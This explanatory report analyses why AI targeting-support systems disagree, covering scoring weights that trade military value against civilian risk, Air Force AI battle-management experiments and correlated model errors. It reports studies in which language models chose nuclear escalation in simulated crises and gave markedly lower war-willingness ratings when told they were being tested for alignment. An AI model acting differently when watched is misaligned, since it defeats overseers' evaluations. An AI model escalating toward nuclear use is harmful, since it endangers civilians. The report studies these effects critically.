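The 9% is not a forecast for two military systems, because systems from rival companies have less in common than the models Singh and Castillo compared. They trained all their models on the same records, used one simple type of model and imposed the same constraints on each, and they suggest that the constraints may have reduced conflict. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the upper limit as a prediction. Engineers with enough labeled cases can also identify which of two models does worse where they conflict and correct that model, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) do in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon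 Set*.

### Systems built at different times

A staff can replace an out-of-date site record with a new file, but what a model learned in training is harder to update because there is no single entry to correct.

Suppose System A learned from images of a desert campaign in 2021, when launchers stood in the open. System B learned from images of a forested front in 2025, where crews hid launchers under nets and built wooden decoys. B is more likely to be right about a netted vehicle among trees, because A's training images include almost none. But A, the older system, may be the better choice if the enemy brings 40-year-old launchers out of storage, because its training images may include that type when B's don't.

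D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on the same images often fail in different ways on new ones. When they tested their 50 models on photographs of everyday objects in unfamiliar settings and positions, pairs of models disagreed on 51% of them, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Copies of a stronger model trained on far more data disagreed on 9% of the ordinary photographs and 25% of the unfamiliar ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor guide to its accuracy on blurred or pixelated ones, so the usual test wouldn't have helped a buyer choose between them.

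A new sensor can have the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values. Two copies that they compared closely were about equally well calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was new to them. Two military systems that used to agree might likewise stop agreeing when a force fits a new camera to its drones. The mechanism doesn't depend on what is in the picture, although the percentages from photographs of household objects don't carry over to military vehicles.

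Recent training data can also be lopsided. Singh and Castillo needed five years to confirm that a released person had not reoffended, so their training data for 2015 to 2018 contained only people who had reoffended. Targeting data may have a similar gap if a force confirms a vehicle's identity mainly when it strikes or captures the vehicle. Its newest confirmed examples would then over-represent the vehicles it chose to attack.

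Software updates can cause conflict between two versions of one system. The limits on conflict between A and B also apply to an old and a new version. If both versions are 95% accurate on yes-or-no judgements and they conflict on 60 objects in 1,000, the update has corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 30. A user who looked only at average accuracy would see no change. Lockfisch and colleagues found something similar when they compared a smaller model design with a larger one. On chest X-rays, accuracy barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.8%, but about 5% of the cases changed from stable to unstable or the other way round.

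### Language models, chance and wording

Some decision-support systems, such as Maven, now include a large language model. An image model normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but a language model's answer often varies because the model builds it one piece at a time and picks each piece partly at random. Two systems that contain the same language model can therefore disagree, and one system can give two different recommendations from the same data.

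*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change their answers when asked the same question again. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, put versions of 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose from five options that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. A model made the same choice in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions, and the figure was 25% for DeepSeek's model and 72% for Google's Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs but not in others.

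Requiring five identical answers is a strict standard, and at least four of the five runs agreed on 67% of the questions. The team shuffled the options each time, so differences between runs could reflect chance, the order of the options, or both. The order probably had little effect in the crisis scenarios, where the models chose each position on the list between about 17% and 23% of the time.

Consistency depended heavily on the subject of the question. When the team asked whether a country should pursue its own nuclear weapons, nearly every answer was no, and all five runs agreed on 99% of the questions. Consistency also didn't imply caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios but chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

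The models also differed from one another. The share of crisis answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar gap in an earlier study, where a small Llama model from Meta escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both models are now old.

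The research closest to targeting is *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested the targets that language models chose in simulated conflicts. The choice of model was the main predictor of legal and moral risk, while the region of the conflict rarely made a significant difference. Terrain did matter in *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 military scenarios in which models made worse decisions in cities than on open or desert ground. The decline was sharper for large open-source models, so two models that perform alike in the desert may perform differently in a city.

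Wording can change a recommendation even when the facts stay the same. Jensen and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study by Shrivastava and colleagues, rewording a prompt in a simulated military crisis changed models' decisions, as did rerunning the prompt. In their own tests, Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points, and the rates for GLM and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each rose by about 4 points.

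In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 language models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war, given forecasts of its success, public support, casualties and cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. It also changed which forecast mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models before the sentence was added, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models afterward.

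Companies often put standing instructions before a user's question, and the user may never see them. Systems A and B could therefore run the same language model but weigh civilian casualties differently because one company's instructions contain an extra sentence.

Time pressure can hide or create a difference between two models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on simulated nuclear crises scored on a scale where 1,000 means strategic nuclear war. Claude typically peaked at about 850 with or without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 without one and 900 with one. A staff that tested the two models only under a deadline might conclude that they have similar tendencies to escalate.

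Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Chupilkin had correct answers to score the models against, so their results can't show that any of these models are equally accurate. They measured inconsistency, a broader problem than predictive multiplicity, in decisions about war and nuclear weapons rather than in lists of trucks and radars. The results also apply to particular versions of the models, and Chupilkin warns that companies can change the models they host without notice. A staff that wants to know why two recommendations differ therefore needs a record of the model version and the full wording of the question behind each one, and it should run each question more than once.

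## Why can systems that see the same objects rank them differently?

Systems A and B may have identical assessments of every object on the map, including the probability that it is real, and still rank the objects differently. To rank targets, software has to compare things that have no common unit, such as the military value of a headquarters and the danger to families living nearby. Designers, staff officers or commanders decide how much weight to give each, whether or not they notice it, and the software uses those weights in its calculations.

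### Three targets and three orders

Both systems detect an air-defence radar, a command post and a fuel depot. Each target gets the same scores from both systems, out of ten, for value, urgency and civilian risk. Value is how much the loss of the target would help the operation, urgency is how soon the chance to strike will pass, and civilian risk is how much harm a strike might do to civilians.

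| Target | Value | Urgency | Civilian risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Command post | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Depot | 7 | 2 | 1 |

A simple way to rank the targets is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Civilian risk gets a negative weight because it should lower the total. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, the command post's total is 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.6.

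| Weights (value, urgency, civilian risk) | Radar | Command post | Depot | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, −0.1 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 | Command post |
| 0.4, 0.4, −0.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 | Radar |
| 0.4, 0.1, −0.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Depot |

Each target comes first under one set of weights, although no score has changed.

The weights set how much civilian risk a target's value can offset. In the top row, one extra point of value offsets seven extra points of civilian risk (0.7 ÷ 0.1). In the bottom row, it offsets less than one point. A commander who would reject the seven-to-one trade-off if an officer described it in words might still approve "0.7, 0.2, −0.1", because the figures look like technical settings.

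Small changes in the weights can also change the order. If the weight on civilian risk stays at −0.1, the command post and the radar tie at 6.1 when value has a weight of 0.6 and urgency 0.3. Weights of 0.65 and 0.25 put the command post first, while 0.55 and 0.35 put the radar first. The depot stays last in both cases, so the staff could rely on its place more than on the order of the top two.

### Choices inside the scores

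Two systems can rank the same target differently if they define "value" differently. Military planners call a target high-value if the enemy commander needs it for his plan, and high-payoff if its loss would help their own plan. According to the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, mission objectives and desired effects determine which high-value targets are also high-payoff targets. A coastal missile battery might be vital to the enemy's defence of a port but matter little to a force attacking inland. If System A scores value to the enemy and System B scores payoff to its own side, A could give the battery a 9 and B a 3.

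The systems may also count benefits over different periods. For example, destroying the radar might be worth 8 points on the first day and nothing afterwards, because the enemy will bring up a spare. Destroying the depot might be worth nothing for two days, while enemy tanks burn the fuel they already carry, and then 4 points a day for five days. If System A counts benefits over 24 hours, it ranks the radar first, by 8 points to 0. If System B counts them over a week, it ranks the depot first, by 20 to 8. A unit whose helicopters have to fly tonight would want A's period, and a staff planning next week's offensive would probably want B's.

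A harder question is whether military value should be able to outweigh civilian risk at all. It can if civilian risk has a negative weight in the score, but not if the system removes every target above a fixed risk limit. If System B uses the weights in the top row of the table but removes every target with a civilian risk above 4, the command post drops off the list and the radar ranks first with a score of 5.8. An officer looking at B's list won't know that the command post exists unless B also displays the targets it removed.

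Two measures of civilian risk can also disagree. For example, one strike might have a 1% chance of killing 200 civilians, and another a 90% chance of killing two. On average they would kill 2 and 1.8 civilians, so a system that scores expected deaths rates them as almost equal, while a system that scores the chance of killing anyone rates the second strike as 90 times as risky.

Finally, a ranking may or may not account for the available weapons. System A ranks targets before it considers weapons. System B multiplies each target's total by the chance that an available weapon would destroy it, which is 50% for the command post in its bunker, 70% for the radar and 90% for the depot. A's totals of 6.6, 5.8 and 5.2 become 3.3, 4.1 and 4.7 in B, which reverses the order. B's order may change again when an aircraft lands to refuel. The staff could use A's list to decide which weapons to request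 and B's to decide what to strike with the weapons it has, but it would have to know which list accounts for available weapons.

### From commander's intent to numbers

Commander's intent should guide all these choices, but it contains no weights. The high-payoff target list gives only the order of the targets, while a weighted ranking also depends on how much more important each target is than the next.

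A commander's list might put air defences first, command posts second and fuel third. System A's builder converts this order into 10, 9 and 8 points, while System B's builder converts it into 10, 5 and 1. Both follow the list. Each system then adds a target's urgency score to its priority points. If an air-defence radar has an urgency of 3 and a fuel convoy has an urgency of 6, System A ranks the convoy first by 14 to 13, and System B ranks the radar first by 13 to 7. The list doesn't specify how much urgency should count, so the staff has to ask the commander.

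Users can also change a system's priorities after it is in place. In late 2025, the US Air Force's Capstone 2025 experiment included Maverick, a Palantir tool used alongside Maven. DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) reports that the Air Force was exploring Maverick as a way to automate matching weapons with targets. Henley's *Capstone 2025* reports that operators noticed discrepancies in Maverick's targeting recommendations early on and changed what it should prioritise. The experiment's director, Captain Stephanie Albanese, said the recommendations then became more accurate.

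Henley, who writes for the Air Force's public affairs office, doesn't explain how the experimenters measured accuracy. If operators judged the recommendations against their own priorities, part of the improvement may have come from the tool now using those same priorities. The experiment also used the same scenario and targets each day, though conditions became more complex, so settings that worked there might not work in another battle.

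Software may also learn priorities from its users. Henley reports in *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain* that, after an earlier experiment in December 2024, Captain Edwardo Ramirez said the AI could quickly learn the preferences of a theatre's decision makers, and that the next step was for it to do so more accurately. If the method works, two copies of the same tool could come to rank the same objects differently because one served a cautious commander and the other a hasty one. Learned preferences may be harder to find than a manually entered weight, and they could remain in the system after the commander who supplied them has left.

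### How a minor target can swap the top two

Two systems with the same scores and weights can still disagree because of how they rescale the scores. One common method sets the lowest score on the current list to 0 and the highest to 1, and spaces the others in between.

For simplicity, this example leaves out civilian risk and weights value and urgency equally. Value runs from 6 to 9 on the three-target list, so the radar gets 0 for value and the command post gets 1. Urgency runs from 2 to 9, so the radar gets 1 and the command post gets (4 − 2) ÷ 7, or 0.29. The command post averages 0.64 and ranks above the radar, which averages 0.50.

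Suppose the list also includes a supply truck with a value of 1 and an urgency of 5. Values now range from 1 to 9, so the radar's rescaled value rises from 0 to 0.63.

| Target | Average with three targets | Average with the truck added |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Command post | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Depot | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Truck | Not on the list | 0.21 |

The radar now ranks first, although nothing about the radar or the command post has changed. This is called rank reversal, and it happens here because the truck, which ranks last, widened the range of values. The three-point gap in value between the radar and the command post used to span the whole range and now spans three-eighths of it, so it counts for less, while their gap in urgency counts as much as before.

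If only System B reports the truck, because its detection threshold is lower than System A's, the two systems will rank different targets first. An officer comparing them would naturally look for a disagreement about the radar or the command post and find none. When the truck drives away, the conflict will disappear, again without an obvious cause.

Designers can prevent this kind of reversal by using a fixed scale. If both systems divide every score by ten, the radar averages 0.75 and the command post 0.65, with or without the truck. The order is then stable, but the equal weights may still be wrong.

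### Seven teams on the same task

The US Air Force has run experiments that resemble the case of A and B. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), several software teams separately build tools for the same task over about two weeks. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then try the tools in simulations. The Air Force gives every team the same model of the decision and of the outputs it expects. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that how to get from the decision to the outputs was "totally up to industry".

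The DASH 1 task in April 2025 came closest to a value judgement. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools had to determine which actions against an object were possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and a military team took part. Average decision time fell sevenfold, and the machines made errors about as often as people, according to Henley. The article does not report whether the five tools rated the same actions as desirable.

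In DASH 2 in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools that ranked the available weapons for an already identified target. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a battle manager could read, so the choice depends mostly on the ranking. Ohlund said the tools could rank solutions by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, but he didn't explain how each company had turned the intent into a ranking.

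The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. The higher figure seems to be an estimate, since the release doesn't describe a second run with the change.

Some of the invalid recommendations came from overlooking the weather. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky is cloudy. If System A accounted for cloud cover and System B didn't, they would rank that weapon differently, and B would be wrong. Claude thought two weeks was too short to build in all the checks. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than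 humans can* (2025) reports that he expected later tools to make fewer such errors.

### What the 97% measured

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved from picking weapons to writing whole plans, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tool's plans were 97% viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for people working without the tools. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the machines took less than one. Henley gives no validity figure for the other six teams' tools, so outsiders can't tell whether 97% was typical or exceptional.

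Much of the best tool's success may have come from work people did before the test. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained that people and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form and translated the written passages for its software. Another company might have translated the same passages differently, giving its tool a different version of the commander's intent. In DASH 2, too, one industry team told DefenseScoop that each team had found its own way to combine the data sources.

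Ohlund acknowledged that the comparison with people was also somewhat lopsided. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. So the 48% is a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff would do on familiar work.

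The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% figure doesn't show that the tool would have avoided the infrared weapon under cloud.

### Tools from different companies in one chain

In May 2026 the Air Force connected several tools in the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes a process in which one tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means for each option, and another added the supporting forces that each pairing would need. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports that each simulation used three tools built by different industry teams. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory, called an orchestrator, passed data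 between them.

A chain like this can combine value judgements that nobody chose as a set. If the first tool weights civilian risk heavily and recommends only jamming a radar, the next tool will never rank a bomb for that radar, even if its own settings favour bombs. If the Air Force could choose between two companies' tools for each of the three steps, it could build eight chains (2 × 2 × 2), and each might produce a different plan from the same data. Mistakes also add up. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

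The orchestrator lets the tools exchange data and definitions, which could remove some disagreements about labels but would not make their weights match. The laboratory also gave users the same screen regardless of which company's software was running. This makes the tools easier to use, but a battle manager might not notice that someone had replaced a tool and its weights unless the screen also identified the tool.

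### No published rate of disagreement

The Air Force's public accounts of DASH and MASH and the press coverage of the experiments don't include how often the tools disagreed with one another. They also don't include a validity figure for MASH. When DefenseScoop reported on MASH, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

The validity figures from DASH don't show how often two systems would disagree. Error rates limit how often systems can conflict about what an object is, because only one answer is right. But a planning problem can have many valid answers, so two tools could both be 100% valid and disagree on every problem. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support. One tool might rank the route that needs the fewest tanker aircraft first, while another might favor the route that avoids the most radars.

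The experiments also differ from a conflict over targeting priority because DASH 2 started with targets that somebody had already picked, and DASH 3 tested plans. The Air Force kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't connect the results with any fielded product. The published figures are the Air Force's own, and they don't always agree. Claude said that in DASH 2 the software took eight seconds where people took 16 minutes, which is 120 times as fast, while Ohlund called it sixteen times as fast. They may have measured different things.

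The data in DASH 3 were unclassified stand-ins for real performance figures, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Budgets have also been small, with the laboratory offering each company at most $36,000 for the July 2026 DASH event, according to Govly's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026). Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that this event tested competing companies' tools through the orchestrator and included rules of engagement that changed during the scenario, but she gives no accuracy or disagreement figures.

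Two other Air Force experiments compared recommendations directly. In June 2025, observers compared the suggestions of an application built under Maven with the choices of operators who worked without it. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) mentions differences but not how many. At Capstone 2025, British forces ran their own tool, Air Power 4.0, in parallel with the US systems, and an American commander praised the "direct comparison" without giving results. The Air Force may already have enough data for a first estimate of how often such tools agree. If the two companies that each produced 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 worked on the same 20 or so problems, an analyst could count how often their tools ranked the same weapon first.

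## Does agreement show that both are right, and is a second system worth keeping?

If Systems A and B analyze the same drone video and both report a launcher at a road junction, they have probably both interpreted the video correctly. But the video itself may be misleading, so their agreement doesn't confirm that a launcher is there. A staff officer may nevertheless treat the two reports as independent confirmation.

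The systems may share more than the video. They may compare the vehicle with copies of the same site record, and their builders may have used the same training images or started from the same underlying model. A dummy launcher that looks real in the video can also fool both systems, however carefully each company worked. Their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right if they often make the same mistakes.

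### What a second "yes" adds

Suppose a force has 2,000 possible targets, half of them valid. The chance that any one of them is valid before either system assesses it, called the prior, is 0.5. Each system marks 90% of the valid targets and 10% of the others as valid. If System A marks a possible target as valid, the chance that it is valid rises to 0.90, because A marks 900 valid targets and 100 others this way.

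If B's errors are independent of A's, B will also flag 90% of those 900 and 10% of those 100 as valid targets. Both systems then flag 810 valid targets and 10 other objects, so an object flagged by both has a probability of 810 ÷ 820, or about 0.99, of being valid.

Correlated errors reduce that figure. Let r be the correlation between the two systems' answers within each group, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If each system says yes to a share p of a group, both say yes to this share:

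p² + r × p × (1 − p)

When r is 0.5, both systems say yes to 85.5% of the valid targets and 5.5% of the others.

| How the errors relate | Valid targets, both say yes | Others, both say yes | Chance of a valid target if both say yes | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 10 | 0.99 | 360 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 855 | 55 | 0.94 | 180 |
| Fully shared | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0 |

If the errors are fully shared, B's yes adds nothing to A's.

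If A says yes and B says no, the two answers cancel out. With independent errors, this happens with 90 valid targets and 90 others, so the chance returns to the prior of 0.5. It would return to 0.1 if only one object in ten were valid, so a split between two equally good systems doesn't always mean even odds. (Unequal systems need a rule for combining their probabilities.)

Shared errors weaken agreement as evidence more when valid targets are rare. If the prior probability that a target is valid is 0.1, one yes raises it to only 0.50. A second yes raises it to 0.90 if the two systems' errors are independent, but only to 0.63 if the correlation between them, r, is 0.5.

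Among pairs of systems that are each wrong 10% of the time, the pair that conflicts least shares the most errors. A buyer may therefore be wrong to take a low rate in the conflicts column as a sign of quality. If A and B conflict on 9% of test objects, the overlap formula from the discussion of equally accurate models gives (10 + 10 − 9) ÷ 2, so both are wrong on 5.5% of objects. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%.

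Two systems can share errors even if they have no code or training data in common, because some objects are harder to identify than others. Suppose the 1,000 invalid targets include 100 good decoys. Each system has an 80% chance of misclassifying each decoy as valid, and also misclassifies 20 of the other 900 objects. Each system still misclassifies 100 invalid targets in total. But even if their errors on any given object are independent, both systems misclassify about 64 of the same objects, nearly all decoys, rather than the 10 that the simple calculation predicted.

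### Twenty-seven programs for one interceptor

Software engineers once hoped that separate development would make errors independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. Supporters argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

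Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th version they trusted.

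Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that people may go wrong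 in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

The programs had at most 1,004 lines, far fewer than a targeting system, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether versions fail independently and had never claimed that the method couldn't work. In a follow-up on the same programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to prevent the faults behind the joint failures.

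AI has since made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometry mistake. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs that could be compared across different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

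Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for groups of three when the majority answer counted. Much of the gain came from outvoting one poor program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Two targeting systems can't form a majority when they disagree, so a staff with only A and B would get a warning of a possible error but no corrected answer.

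### Fifteen language models and one vote

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

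Models sold under different company names can also be closely related. One model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A customer who bought both to check one against the other would have paid for two models that make nearly the same mistakes.

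Shared errors can also distort testing. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. A force that tested System A against System B's answers would have the same problem.

More models don't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model was right on 90.5% of them, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model had the correct answer to most of the questions the vote got wrong.

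Weak models, the worst of which was right only 57.7% of the time, lowered the vote's accuracy. But they don't fully explain the result, because the models' average accuracy was about 75%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best.

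Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the researchers hadn't supplied or on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. Targeting systems can also fail together when they lack the same information. If the drone never filmed the back of a building, neither A nor B can detect the ambulances parked there.

A staff might also run one language model many times and treat a consistent answer as reliable. Repeated runs can expose an unstable recommendation, but a stable one may still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether consistent answers were correct, using 50 answers per question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

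In a much smaller check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong answer on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. For the strongest Claude model, the overlap was too small to rule out chance.

Buyers may be able to look for models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers together. A compression program can store two answers in less space if they share patterns. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the study found that pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures on all ten sets of test questions. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation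 of −0.22, so buyers could use the measure to help narrow a list of candidates but not to establish that two models are independent.

### What carries over to sensor models

None of these studies tested models that identify vehicles from radar or drone video, so their percentages don't apply to such models. Rival companies train their language models on much of the same public text. Military suppliers may have image collections that overlap less, or the government may give them all the same images.

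The effect of hard cases should carry over to targeting systems, because a blurred vehicle under a net is hard for any system that sees only that image. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of one image model provide some evidence. The copies had an error rate of 24% and two of them typically disagreed on 16% of the photographs, so by the overlap formula both must have been wrong on at least 16%. Independent errors would have coincided on only 6%. The copies had the same design and training images, so two companies' systems would probably share fewer errors than these copies did.

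A second system is likely to add more if it uses a different sensor than if it analyzes the same video. If A uses the drone's camera and B uses a radar, a painted wooden launcher might fool A but not B. Their errors still wouldn't be fully independent, since an enemy can build a decoy to fool both sensors, and both systems may rely on the same out-of-date site record.

### Disagreement as a warning

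Engineers have long used disagreement between two programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which ran two programs side by side to control its wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. Swedish railways around Gothenburg used two programs for signals, which turned red if the results differed. A targeting staff has no equally safe default, because a launcher it doesn't strike may fire.

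A conflict might also be a sign of deception. Suppose 20 of 1,000 objects are decoys or have been otherwise manipulated, and A and B conflict on 30% of those but on only 5% of ordinary objects. They would conflict on 6 manipulated objects and 49 ordinary ones. An object they conflict on would then have an 11% chance of having been manipulated, compared with 2% for all objects. That may justify a second look, although most conflicts would involve ordinary objects, and checking only the conflicts would miss the other 14 manipulated objects.

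The calculation changes if manipulation fools both systems alike. If every decoy did so, the systems would never conflict about decoys, and a conflict would be evidence that the object was not a decoy. Since 2013, computer scientists have repeatedly found that an image altered to fool one model often fools others, including models trained on different images. Making several models give the same chosen wrong answer has generally been harder, though not impossible. An altered image might therefore lead A to report a bus and B a fuel truck, and the conflict would alert the staff even though both were wrong. Much of this research used digitally altered pictures of everyday objects, so it doesn't show how often a physical decoy would fool two military systems.

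Whether a second system can expose tampering depends largely on where the tampering happens.

| What has gone wrong | Could System B expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone inserted false data into the shared feed | Unlikely, unless B checks another source |
| A decoy imitates a launcher on camera | Perhaps, especially if B uses another sensor |
| Someone changed A's copy of a site record | Yes, if B has its own copy |
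| Someone corrupted A's training images | Yes, if B learned from other images |

The staff may learn more from a sudden change in the conflict rate than from a single conflict. If A and B usually conflict on 5% of vehicles but conflict on 15% in one valley this morning, something has probably changed. The enemy may have brought in decoys, but fog, a new camera or last night's software update could have the same effect. The staff can notice the change only if it has recorded how often the systems normally conflict.

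### One system or several?

The Pentagon has moved towards one system. In a March 2026 letter, Feinberg ordered Maven to become a program of record, which he said would streamline adoption across the armed forces and provide stable, long-term funding, Newsmax reports. He also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir.

A common system saves time because the staff has one target list and doesn't have to explain why two differ. Officers who move between commands already know how to use it, and units can discuss "track 1057" and mean the same vehicle. Each system that Maven replaced would have needed its own training and updates. A programme can also spend its whole testing budget on one system, which may improve accuracy more than splitting the money between two.

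But a mistake in a common system affects everyone who uses it. If every Maven user relied on a model that mistook one kind of bus for a launcher, they could all make that mistake, and no other system would show a different result. Once someone finds the fault, though, one correction can reach every unit.

Cross-checking also means either missing more valid targets or giving analysts more work. In the example with 1,000 valid targets and 1,000 other objects, one system alone wrongly approves 100 objects and misses 100 valid targets. If the force acts only when A and B both approve, and their errors are independent, wrong approvals fall to 10 but missed targets rise to 190. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 55 and 145. The staff could instead send every disagreement to an analyst, which would require 360 extra checks if the errors are independent and 180 if the correlation is 0.5.

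Competition is another reason to keep more than one supplier. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025, Newsmax reports. Wider use may explain the increase, but a buyer with no working alternative has little to compare the price with and would find it hard to switch suppliers. The Pentagon could get some of the benefit of competition by inviting rivals to regular tests, without giving every unit two systems.

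Having several systems can also protect a force against losing one, but only if they don't depend on the same parts. When the Pentagon told its vendors to stop using Claude, for example, a second targeting system would have been little help if it also ran on Claude. Likewise, two systems that share a data centre or satellite link could both be lost if it failed.

A force could also give everyone one map and use separately built models behind it, as the Air Force's MASH experiment did when it put several companies' tools behind one screen. A second model might check only the top 20 objects on the list, where a mistake would matter most and an analyst has time to look at conflicts. This would keep most of the speed of a common system, but any error in the map's positions or site records would affect both models.

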